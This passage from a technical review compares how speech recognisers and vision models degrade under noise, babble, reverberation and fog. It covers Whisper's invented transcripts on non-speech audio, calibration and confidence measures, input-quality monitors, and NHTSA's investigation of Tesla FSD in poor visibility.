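| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 7.0% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, noise added at most about two percentage points to the error rate. At 0 dB, where speech and noise are equally strong, it added between 2.5 and 16 points. The error rate rose by far fewer points for the largest Whisper model than for the smallest, but the proportional increase was about equal, with both rates more than doubling from their level on clean speech.

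The language spoken can affect error rates more than noise as loud as the speech (0 dB). In Chinese, Whisper large-v3 got 8.8% of characters wrong in clean speech and 17.3% at 0 dB, while Qwen3-ASR got 3.1% and 5.4% wrong.

The English table may overstate Whisper large-v3's accuracy. Li and colleagues used that model to flag synthetic recordings for closer inspection, so the remaining recordings may be ones it transcribes well. On the recordings Ginjala and colleagues used, Qwen3-ASR did about as well as it did here, but Whisper's large version did much worse.

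Noise may also reduce recognition accuracy more for human speech than for synthetic speech. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that records conversations for people with poor memory and answers questions about them. Its speech recogniser was tested on human speech from LibriSpeech with added noise. The WER was 5.7% without noise, 7.2% at 20 dB, 9.3% at 10 dB and 10.6% at 5 dB. The rise of 3.6 points at 10 dB is three times that of Whisper large-v3 in the table. Different noise or a weaker recogniser could explain the larger rise. Li and colleagues' use of synthetic voices could also explain it, because they generated three versions of every query and kept the one that a recogniser transcribed best.

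At 5 dB, 93% of the errors that Jawaid and colleagues counted were substitutions, and the recogniser left out only 0.27% of the words. They point out that, unlike a gap, a wrong word in a fluent sentence gives the reader no sign of an error. Noise didn't create this pattern, because substitutions also made up 94% of the errors in clean speech.

### Other people's voices do the most harm

Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, compared kinds of noise at the same SNR. They built a recogniser small enough to run on a five-dollar chip and tested it against three other small recognisers on 300 LibriSpeech sentences. Most of the noise came from recordings of real places. For babble, they mixed the voices of four other people. They also simulated a room in which the speaker sat 2 m from the microphone, using two reverberation times (the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB). The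 table gives word error rates in per cent.

| Condition | Oído transducer | Moonshine tiny | Whisper tiny | Vosk small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| Car, 5 dB | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| Kitchen, 5 dB | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| Living room, 5 dB | 4.2 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Cafeteria, 10 dB | 3.9 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| Cafeteria, 5 dB | 7.2 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 24.7 |
| Babble, 10 dB | 8.4 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 36.7 |
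| Babble, 5 dB | 25.9 | 37.3 | 35.9 | 70.9 |
| Reverberation, 0.4 s | 4.6 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| Reverberation, 0.8 s | 12.4 | 28.6 | 22.5 | 33.6 |

At 5 dB, car noise raised Whisper tiny's error rate by 0.3 points, while babble raised it by 30 points. Babble also raised error rates more than car noise did for every other recogniser in the table. The comparison between recognisers may be less reliable, because the researchers were testing their own product.

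Part of the difference comes from frequency, because a car's low rumble leaves most consonants audible, while babble is strongest at the same frequencies as speech. Unlike steady noise, babble also rises and falls at the pace of speech and contains real vowels and consonants, so a detector that has learned to respond to an "s" will also respond to one spoken at the next table.

With four background voices, the recogniser probably isn't just transcribing the wrong person. Each voice has a quarter of the babble's power, or 6 dB less, so when the babble is 5 dB below the main speaker, each voice is about 11 dB below. No single voice stands out, but together they cover much of what the main speaker says.

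Errors also rise sharply once babble passes a certain level. Going from 10 dB to 5 dB multiplied the errors of the first three recognisers by 2.5 to 3. Doubling the distance to the microphone lowers the speech level by about 6 dB in the open air, so someone who moves a phone from 30 to 60 cm away in a crowd could go from a usable transcript to one with a third of the words wrong.

Reverberation impaired recognition about as much as moderate noise. For the Oído transducer and Whisper tiny, a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds was slightly worse than cafeteria noise at 10 dB. Jawaid and colleagues found much the same with a different recogniser, which had a WER of 10.0% with light reverberation (0.35 seconds) and 9.3% with noise at 10 dB. They transcribed only part of the test set in each condition, 920 sentences with reverberation and 1,288 with noise, so the difference between those two figures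 means little. In both studies, an ordinary echoing room was a serious problem even when it was quiet.

### People and machines in the same noise

In the listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues, people did better than the small recogniser QuartzNet but worse than Whisper's large version. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) also compared recognisers with British listeners, using pub noise and steady noise with the same average mix of frequencies as speech. The listeners did better than every recogniser except Whisper's large version, which beat them in every condition but the pub noise.

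So the best recognisers can now outperform people in some kinds of noise, but small ones, including many that would fit on a cheap device, cannot. Whisper lost its lead in pub noise, which supports the idea that competing voices are especially difficult. Frequency alone doesn't explain the loss, because the steady noise covered the same frequencies.

These tests probably understate how well people do in a real pub. A listener there can use two ears to tell that the wanted voice comes from across the table and another from behind, and can also watch the speaker's lips. A single-channel recording removes both advantages.

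### Does mixed noise predict real rooms?

In all the noise tests in the tables above, the researchers added the noise by computer, so the recordings lack the raised voices and altered vowels of people speaking in noisy places. The SNR set by the tester already accounts for the benefit of speaking louder, but not for the other changes in the voice, which could make recognition easier or harder.

The CHiME challenges are competitions in recognising speech in noisy places. For the third, in 2015, people read sentences to a tablet in cafés, on buses, at street junctions and in pedestrian areas. The organisers also simulated such recordings by mixing speech with recorded background noise. Their baseline recogniser made clearly more errors on the real test recordings than on the simulated ones, so mixing had understated the difficulty. For the fifth, in 2018, the organisers recorded dinner parties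 in people's homes. That year's baseline recogniser got most of the words wrong when it used microphones placed around the room. Recognisers have improved greatly since, so these results are better evidence about the test method than about current error rates.

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, reports how error rates varied with noise that was already in the recordings. The researchers used another model to estimate the strength of the speech relative to the noise, and sorted the recordings into eight groups by this estimate. They measured the character error rate, which is calculated like the WER but with characters instead of words. It was highest and most variable in the noisiest 1% of recordings. In the next 4%, the version with a language model as its decoder stayed at or below 10% in every group of languages. In the remaining 95%,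 the rate hardly changed with noise. Noise affected the rate no more for languages with little training data than for the others.

This is encouraging, but the noisiest 5% of a collection may still be fairly clean if the rest is very clean. *Omnilingual ASR* itself notes that many public speech collections consist mainly of people reading aloud in a studio. For 13 languages, the researchers had both older recordings and new ones of spontaneous, often noisy speech. A model trained without the new recordings got 39.5% of the characters wrong on them, compared with 11.5% for a model trained with them. The new recordings also had new speakers and more casual speech, so noise accounts for only part of that gap.

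How people talk may matter more than the noise. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez also tested their recognisers on meetings, recorded through headset microphones with no noise added. Whisper tiny got 21.5% of the words wrong, compared with 12.3% on audiobook sentences with cafeteria noise at 5 dB. The Oído transducer got 19.2% wrong in the meetings. REMORA's recogniser got 12.3% of the words wrong on a part of LibriSpeech with harder speakers and recordings, worse than its result on the easier part with noise at 5 dB.

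Error rates measured on LibriSpeech may also be too low because recognisers have adapted to it. Lebryk and colleagues found that benchmark-specific behaviour was common among the highest-scoring recognisers on LibriSpeech and one other public collection. Some words have two spellings that sound alike, such as "any one" and "anyone". A recogniser that picks the spelling in the official transcript more often than chance must be using something other than the sound of the word.

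Mixing noise into recorded speech is therefore a reasonable way to show that babble causes more errors than a car engine, because each comparison uses the same sentences. But it doesn't reliably predict how many words a recogniser will get wrong at a real dinner table, and the available evidence suggests that its estimates are too low.

### From wrong words to wrong search results

In voice search, a recogniser usually transcribes the query, and a search program then ranks documents for it. Li and colleagues tracked errors through both stages. They tested BM25, a long-established method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and newer methods that convert the query and documents into lists of numbers to compare their meanings.

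Their score, nDCG@10, rewards relevant documents that appear near the top of the first ten results:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $\text{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the document in position $i$, and $Z$ is the highest possible value of the sum for that query, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it ranks first, 0.63 when second, 0.43 when fourth and 0 when below tenth.

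| English query | WER | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | – | 0.391 | 0.669 |
| Whisper large-v3, clean | 3.3% | 0.359 | 0.645 |
| Whisper large-v3, 0 dB | 7.8% | 0.337 | 0.612 |
| Whisper tiny, clean | 10.3% | 0.297 | 0.586 |
| Whisper tiny, 0 dB | 26.5% | 0.234 | 0.467 |

For BM25 with the large Whisper model, switching from typed queries to clean speech hurt retrieval more than adding noise did. A query has only a few words, and the rare ones, such as a surname or the name of a drug, mostly determine the results. Recognisers also easily get these words wrong. The WER gives a wrong surname, which can ruin a search, the same weight as a wrong "the", which seldom matters.

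Li and colleagues conclude that searching by meaning compensates for transcription errors. This is partly true when spoken queries are compared with typed ones. With Whisper tiny at 0 dB, BM25 lost 40% of its typed-query score and the Qwen search model lost 30%. But from clean speech to 0 dB, they lost almost the same share, 21% for BM25 and 20% for Qwen. One possible reason is that many errors in clean speech are odd spellings that leave the meaning recognisable, whereas noise more often produces a different word.

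The assistant in REMORA stores its transcripts and later uses them to answer questions. If noise makes it transcribe an appointment time incorrectly, it can cite the right conversation as its source and still give the wrong time. The recogniser's word error rate (WER) doesn't show how often this happens, and Jawaid and colleagues have not yet measured how accurate the answers are.

### Voice models that skip the transcript

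Some newer systems convert sound directly into internal values, without first writing a transcript, and use those values to search or compose a spoken reply. In principle this should help in noise. A recogniser that can't tell "fifteen" from "fifty" has to write one of them, and the next program receives no indication that the word was uncertain. A model that works directly from the sound could keep both possibilities open until the rest of the request shows which was meant.

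The limited evidence doesn't show this advantage. Li and colleagues tested one search model of this kind, Omni-Embed-Nemotron-3B. Its score fell by 14% in Chinese and 8% in English between clean speech and 0 dB. The score of a system that transcribed the speech first and then searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell by 6% in Chinese and 5% in English, and was higher in every condition.

They nevertheless describe the direct model as more stable because its scores have a smaller standard deviation. But they calculated that figure across both languages and all noise levels together. For the system with a transcript, the difference between its Chinese and English scores is far larger than the effect of noise, so the standard deviation mainly reflects the difference between languages. The direct model is also much smaller than the search model it was compared with, so the results don't show whether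 skipping the transcript is itself a good idea.

In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) had people rate the replies of 15 voice agents, which are systems that hold a spoken conversation. Ten took in speech directly, and five chained separate programs together. One task imitated a bad telephone line. The three best scores for performance under difficult conditions, between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, went to agents that take in speech directly. But that score also covers urgent and hostile callers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a bad line. The researchers also work for Hume AI, which sells voice models.

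Models with access to the sound don't always use it well. Ayllon and colleagues also gave the agents the same requests as sound and as a transcript, in situations where the caller's tone mattered. Ten of the 15 agents replied less well to the sound than to the transcript in nine natural scenarios, but ten of the 15 replied better to the sound in ten scripted ones. How these agents behave as background noise increases step by step remains largely unmeasured. It is also harder to measure, because without a transcript testers can't count wrong words and have to judge the reply instead.

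### Text written when nobody spoke

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Mateusz Barański and his colleagues played 301,317 recordings without speech to Whisper large-v3. Most came from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips, and others from three smaller collections. The researchers used the labels to remove anything with speech, singing or other human voices, and removed all music because it might contain lyrics. They added 9,301 files of silence or artificial noise, between 0.1 and 30 seconds long.

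Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3%. In about one in eleven of these transcripts, it got stuck repeating a piece of text.

A few phrases account for much of the invented text. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of it and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Whisper also produced "subtitles by the amara org community" and "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" hundreds of times each. The researchers trace many of these phrases to video subtitles in its training data, where such lines often appear in the last seconds of a clip. They also found an obscene threat among the outputs, which could do serious damage in a medical or legal record.

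The 40.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers relied on labels to exclude speech, and labels can miss a voice in the background. The common outputs also include "meow", which isn't entirely an invention if the recording is of a cat.

The type of sound made only a moderate difference. In a separate test with 10-second clips, the share with invented text ranged from 31% for environmental and background sounds to 49% for sounds of unclear origin, with natural sounds at 44%. The length of the recording mattered more. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 sounds to fixed lengths. They then added such sounds to 80 spoken sentences that Whisper had transcribed perfectly, placing them before the speech, after it, or both. In half of these tests, the sound also continued under the speech, at an SNR of 9 dB.

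| Length of sound | Sound alone | Sound beside speech | Sound beside and under speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 52.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 s | 11.6% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 s | 27.4% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 s | 62.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |

The columns with speech count only repetitions and phrases from a list of those known to be invented, so they probably miss some invented text. The column for sounds alone counts any text, but its 200 sounds were not typical. Whisper wrote text for 70.5% of them at their original lengths, compared with 40.3% for the whole collection. The trend with length is therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

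When the noise only overlapped the speech, with nothing before or after it, invented text appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts. Long stretches without speech led to invented text more often, even when they were silent. It appeared in 17.1% of the transcripts when the researchers added silence and 21.1% when they added sounds. The rate rose markedly once a recording exceeded 30 seconds, the length of audio that Whisper processes at a time. Whisper uses extra rules to join the pieces of longer recordings, and the researchers suspect that these rules are partly responsible.

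Invented text can greatly raise the word error rate (WER). In a further test with new sounds, only 21.3% of the transcripts contained detected inventions, but the WER over the whole set was 104.8%. A single repeated phrase can add hundreds of words to the transcript of a ten-word sentence. The average therefore hides the difference between the majority of transcripts, which were mostly fine, and the minority, which were useless.

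The silencing test by Ginjala and colleagues suggests that other recognisers may invent less text. Nobody seems to have run the newer systems from that test on a collection as large as this one, so the 40.3% applies only to Whisper large-v3.

The rate in ordinary recordings is much lower, because somebody is speaking most of the time. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the service on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for people whose recordings contained a larger share of time without speech, which fits the results with added sounds. Whisper therefore has more opportunities to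 invent text when a microphone is left on in an empty room than during brisk dictation.

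## Which inputs are most easily misclassified, and can a system recognise them?

A model that labels 90% of rainy pictures correctly might make its errors at random, or it might repeatedly fail on the same tenth of the pictures. Its average accuracy is the same either way. A system can avoid the errors only if they occur on inputs it can recognise, so testers need to score each input separately.

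### Scores for single inputs

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, made many natural variants of each test picture, which they call its neighbours. The neighbour accuracy is the share of the versions, including the original, that a model labels correctly. A picture is weak if this share falls below a cutoff, such as 75%, and strong otherwise. They also measured how much the labels vary, using the Simpson index

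$$\lambda = \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of versions that receive label $k$. The index is 1 when all versions get the same label and falls as the labels become more varied. Suppose a model labels ten versions of each of three van photographs:

| Photograph | Labels | Neighbour accuracy | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 van, 1 bus | 90% | 0.82 |
| B | 4 van, 3 bus, 2 tent, 1 fountain | 40% | 0.30 |
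| C | 10 bus | 0% | 1.00 |

A is strong, while B and C are weak. But the model gives C the same wrong label every time, so C isn't borderline.

In their main tests, Zhong and colleagues rotated each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels, rather than simulating weather. They tested three networks on three collections of small pictures. The networks labelled 89% to 91% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, yet 42% of those pictures were weak at the 75% cutoff. The weak pictures were mostly the same across networks. Neighbour accuracy differed by less than 20 points between any two networks for 60% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 81% of a collection of house numbers.

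The researchers compared weak and strong pictures in the network's second-to-last layer, which represents each picture as a list of numbers. They divided a picture's distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the centre of the nearest other class. In one CIFAR-10 network, the ratio averaged 0.96 for pictures with a neighbour accuracy below 50% and 0.58 for the rest. The weak pictures therefore lay about midway between two classes, near the decision boundary. The weaker a picture was, the more its variants scattered over different labels.

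Zhong and colleagues built two detectors from these findings. DeepRobust-W is a small network that predicts whether a picture is weak from the list of numbers in the model's second-to-last layer. It is trained on pictures whose neighbour accuracy is known. DeepRobust-B uses only the model's answers. It makes 15 variants of a new picture, computes $\lambda$ from their labels, and flags the picture as weak if $\lambda$ is low. The table compares the detectors with simply flagging low-confidence answers, on one CIFAR-10 network with roughly 5,100 weak test pictures.

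| Method | Weak pictures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1,218 | 206 |
| DeepRobust-W | 3,844 | 764 |
| DeepRobust-B | 4,714 | 257 |

Using low confidence to find weak pictures missed about three quarters of them, many of which the network labelled correctly and with high confidence. DeepRobust-B achieved an excellent result partly because it tries the same rotations and shifts that define a weak picture. It would also pass photograph C, whose labels all agree.

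The researchers used rain and fog only when they tested networks that steer a simulated car. They added heavy rain to half of the variants and fog to the other half, and accepted a steering angle if it was close enough to the correct one. Of the frames that one network handled correctly in clear conditions, 45.8% were weak at the 75% cutoff. DeepRobust-W's average F1 score, which combines the share of weak inputs found with the share of alarms that are right, was 58.2% for the steering networks, compared with 76.9% for the classifiers. For one steering network, half of DeepRobust-W's alarms were false. DeepRobust-B doesn't work for steering because two predicted angles are almost never exactly equal. A moving car also has little time to try 15 variants.

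Neighbour accuracy gives every variant the same weight, although drizzle is more common than thick fog. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, instead estimate how likely an answer is to change in use. A tester describes how likely different perturbations of an input are, draws many samples accordingly, and counts how often the answer changes. The margin alone doesn't give this probability. An input very close to the boundary in one direction may be less likely to change class than one farther away with the boundary on several sides, if the weather rarely moves the first input in that direction. When Scher and Trügler ranked inputs from two small datasets by margin and by probability of change, the rankings partly differed.

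The researchers drew 10,000 samples for each input, which had at most 32 values. They warn that this brute-force method fails when inputs have very many values, as photographs do. A tester might avoid the problem by sampling a few settings, such as visibility and rainfall, rather than every pixel.

### Errors on inputs that are hard in themselves

A picture can lie near a model's decision boundary because the picture is ambiguous or because the model's boundary is in the wrong place. These causes can seldom be separated in photographs, since nobody can define exactly where vans end and buses begin. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, invented a task with exact answers. A program draws a curve in a 60-by-60-pixel picture, and a network has to classify the curve as crossing itself or not. The program builds each curve from a set of numbers. The researchers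 changed these numbers gradually and recomputed the correct answer to estimate how far the curve was from the true class boundary, where the correct answer changes.

A network trained on 66 million curves correctly classified 98.75% of new ones. Of the curves it got wrong, 53% lay within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary curves. This implies an error rate of about 10% very near the boundary and about 0.6% elsewhere. Many of the misclassified crossings were also hard for a person to spot.

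Adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes chosen to fool a model, affected the same network differently. They reduced its accuracy to 12.9%, and the curves it misclassified were no closer to the true boundary than curves in general. Many of these errors were on obvious crossings.

The experiment shows that a network's ordinary errors can be concentrated on objectively hard inputs. But the network had nearly unlimited training data, and the same program generated the training and test curves. With about 33,000 training curves, the network reached only 89.4% accuracy. The main test also did not include anything like weather, which changes the pictures without making the correct answer ambiguous. When Inception mistook a minivan in fog for a fountain, the picture had crossed the model's boundary between the two classes but was far from any true boundary.

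### Answers that change from frame to frame

Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so they provide natural variants that nobody has to generate. Hendrycks and Dietterich imitated this in ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C in which each picture becomes a short sequence and a change, such as brightness, grows slightly from one frame to the next. Their score is the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels. For a sequence of $n$ frames $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a model $f$, it is

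$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) \neq f(x_{j-1})\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The benchmark averages this over many sequences. For random noise, which has no natural order, it compares each frame with the first one instead.

Suppose a van appears in ten frames. If a model labels the sixth frame "bus" and all the others "van", the label changes twice across nine pairs of consecutive frames, a flip rate of 22%. If it labels the first five frames "van" and the last five "bus", the label changes only once, a rate of 11%, although the model is wrong five times as often. Some video tests therefore also check whether the labels are right, and count a frame as correct only if the model labels both it and the surrounding frames correctly.

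A system in use has no correct labels to check its predictions against, but it can count how often the predicted label changes between frames, and it can override a single odd frame by majority vote across nearby frames. Neither method helps much in steady fog, which may cause the same wrong prediction in every frame, so that the label never changes.

### Does confidence fall as much as accuracy?

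Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, usually the probability of the chosen label. Calibration is the agreement between this confidence and how often the model is right. To measure it, testers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, with an average confidence of 85%. If 130 of those 200 are right, their accuracy is 65%, so the gap is 20 points and the bin adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 points to the total.

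The formula treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Accuracy can also be misleading in small bins. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) plots the calibration of three proprietary vision-language models on corrupted pictures, and notes that a bin with only one or two answers shows an accuracy of 100% if they are all correct.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for catching errors. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Testers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 when confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones and 0.5 when it does no better than chance.

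In bad weather, a model's confidence usually falls less than its accuracy. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained a small network on clear pictures of traffic signs. In the heaviest synthetic rain, its accuracy was 57.9% and its calibration error exceeded 30 points, though some kinds of training reduce that error. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to pictures in 25 broad categories. At severities that lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 30 points, its confidence fell by an average of 18.6 points. Confidence fell by only 10.8 points when unfamiliar kinds of object in familiar categories caused the same loss of accuracy, so the network reacted to visible damage, but by too little to match its drop in accuracy.

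Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can react even less. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) used Koschmieder's law to add fog to 1,000 photographs, then asked five small models to identify the object in a red box from four options. Accuracy stayed close to its fog-free level at a visibility of 62.5 m and fell to chance (25%) at about 4 m. These distances are approximate because they estimated depth from single photographs. They also tested whether the models would decline to answer when given a fifth option. The table shows the results at 7.8 m.

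| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Declined, "too unclear to decide" | Declined, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 82% | 85% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 85% | 95% | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 68% | 97% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 82% | 92% | 91% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 39% | 100% | 99% |

Four of the models remained far too confident, but they usually declined to answer when one of the options was that the picture was too unclear. Offering this option can therefore give a better warning than the models' confidence, depending on the question. When Fauzan and Surya asked yes-or-no questions about the same objects, these four models declined at most 10% of the time at 7.8 m. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clean pictures, so its choice is useless as a warning.

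Testing with ImageNet-C's fog would have revealed little of this. Fauzan and Surya matched its five severity levels to visibilities from roughly 110 m down to 55 m, and in that range all five models still did about as well as on clean pictures.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a smaller test in which darkness had the same effect as fog. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on 100 food photographs fell from 99% to 22%, while its confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words it wrote, fell by only about 6 points. Its stated confidence, given when asked, was about 87% to 90% under all conditions. All these models are small, and larger ones may be better at recognising a bad picture. In Fauzan and Surya's densest fog, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's stated confidence fell to 61%, while the 2-billion-parameter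 version's stayed at 90%.

In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested a medium-sized version of Whisper on 400 sentences with noise that imitated the frequencies and rhythm of speech but contained no words.

| SNR | Calibration error | Tokens that are wrong but have confidence above 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 4.1 points | 5.0% |
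| 0 to 5 dB | 3.6 points | 5.0% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 3.8 points | 5.1% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 5.7 points | 8.1% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 11.2 points | 12.7% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 24.0 points | 22.4% |

Whisper's word errors increased rapidly once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 0 dB, but its confidence stayed calibrated until the noise was considerably louder than the speech. Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinated transcripts before the analysis, so these results don't show how confident Whisper is when it invents text.

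A separate program can lower confidence that is too high without changing the transcript. Huo and colleagues built one that reduced the calibration error from 8.6 to 3.6 points at −5 dB and below, but doubled it between −5 and 0 dB. The program barely improved how well confidence separated right tokens from wrong ones. Lowering every confidence score brings the average closer to the accuracy, but catching errors requires wrong tokens to score lower than right ones.

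### Past the boundary

A system that flags its low-confidence answers can still miss errors, because confidence is not always lowest where errors are likely. The toy classifier from the beginning, which switches from "minivan" to "fountain" at a contrast of 40, illustrates this. The table shows picture B, a minivan, as the fog thickens.

| Contrast | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 46 (clear air) | minivan | 77% |
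| 40 | tie | 50% |
| 36 | fountain | 69% |
| 25 | fountain | 95% |
| 10 | fountain | 99.8% |

A system that flags every answer with a confidence below 80% gives a warning at contrasts between about 33 and 47. In thicker fog the warning stops, although the answer is still wrong. Confidence depends on the input's distance from the decision boundary, whichever side it is on, so a large shift can move a picture far enough past the boundary that the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

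The fog tests fit part of this account. Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence separated right from wrong answers well in thinner fog but hardly at all in the thickest, with an AUROC of 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 m, 0.89 at 15.6 m and 0.53 at 2 m. When Fauzan and Surya pooled their results for fog and murky water at visibilities of 15.6 m or less, only 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

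But the explanation drawn from the toy classifier may be wrong for these errors. Qwen3-VL-2B's average confidence was 81% in the thickest fog and 82% for a plain grey picture. The model therefore seems to have fallen back on the answers it gives without a picture, rather than finding strong evidence for a wrong object. In the yes-or-no test, it answered "No" to nearly every question in such fog, with almost 100% confidence.

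Low confidence is therefore good evidence that an input is borderline, but high confidence is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Zhong and colleagues' results support this even without weather effects. In the CIFAR-10 example, about 86% of the pictures flagged for low confidence were weak, but most weak pictures had high confidence.

### Monitors that check the input

A system can also run a separate check on the input. Any such check will sometimes miss a wrong answer and sometimes raise a false alarm about a right one. A stricter threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

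False alarms easily outnumber real ones when errors are rare. Even in mild noise, a threshold on Whisper's confidence accepts about 25% of the wrong tokens and rejects about 25% of the right ones when it is set to make those two rates equal. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, that threshold catches about 38 errors and raises about 238 false alarms.

Detectors of unusual inputs estimate how much an input differs from the training data. Su and colleagues tested three common measures. The simplest is the probability of the chosen label. The energy score uses the overall size of the raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities, so raw scores of 12 and 8 give the same probabilities as 4 and 0 but very different energy scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's internal values are from the centre of the nearest known class, so it can flag a strange picture even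 when the model is confident. All three flagged the unfamiliar kinds of object only weakly. Su and colleagues didn't test them on weather, which might be easier to detect because it changes the whole picture.

A model can classify an unusual input correctly and misclassify an ordinary one. A detector of unusual inputs might therefore flag every foggy picture, even though the model handles light fog well, and miss a sunny picture that falls near the boundary between two classes.

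Image-quality monitors measure properties of the picture, such as brightness, sharpness, contrast or a blocked lens. Tesla's cars run software meant to detect a degraded camera view. Ferdous recommends running such a check before the model, because the model's confidence was unreliable in the dark, but did not build one. Choosing a threshold is difficult. According to Fauzan and Surya, Qwen3-VL-2B named 74% of the objects correctly at a visibility of 15.6 m, so a monitor that rejects every such picture would prevent 26 errors per 100 pictures but discard 74 right answers. At 7.8 m it would prevent 62 errors and discard 38 right answers. A single threshold for the whole picture also ignores distance, since the same fog can hide a pedestrian at 50 m and barely affect one at 5 m.

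For sound, the usual monitor is a voice-activity detector, which estimates whether someone is speaking in each short slice of a recording, not whether a recogniser will get the words right. *Attention Is Not Always the Answer* (2025) evaluates detectors by their false alarm rate, their missing rate and the sum of the two. The sum weights both errors equally, but their effects differ. When a detector misses speech, words are lost from the transcript, while a false alarm passes noise to a recogniser that may turn it into text.

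The rates also depend on who labelled the recordings and why. *ClusterVAD* (2026) distinguishes pauses within one person's turn from gaps between two speakers. Some datasets label both as non-speech and others label only the gaps, so a detector that marks every short pause as non-speech can do well on one dataset and badly on another.

*Window Size Matters* (Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested three speech detectors on about seven hours of noisy speech. The researchers measured the probability that a slice of audio with speech gets a higher score than one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. TEN VAD, a small neural network that their company uses in its own service, reached 0.917, compared with about 0.75 for a detector that only measures loudness. Silero VAD, another neural network, ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 depending on slice length, probably because some lengths didn't suit its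 design.

Babble was by far the hardest noise for TEN VAD, whose score fell from 0.916 at 20 dB to 0.766 at 10 dB, 0.555 at 0 dB and 0.509 at −5 dB. The test counts only the main speaker as speech, so a detector that responds to other voices is marked wrong. Such a detector can signal to a recogniser that a room has gone quiet, but it is little help in a crowded café, where the recogniser also makes many of its errors.

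## What has happened in systems in use?

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's cars detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their cameras' view. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added an input monitor, a program meant to detect a degraded camera view and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this monitor fails in conditions common on the road.

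### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes, which it summarised in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In each, a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone.

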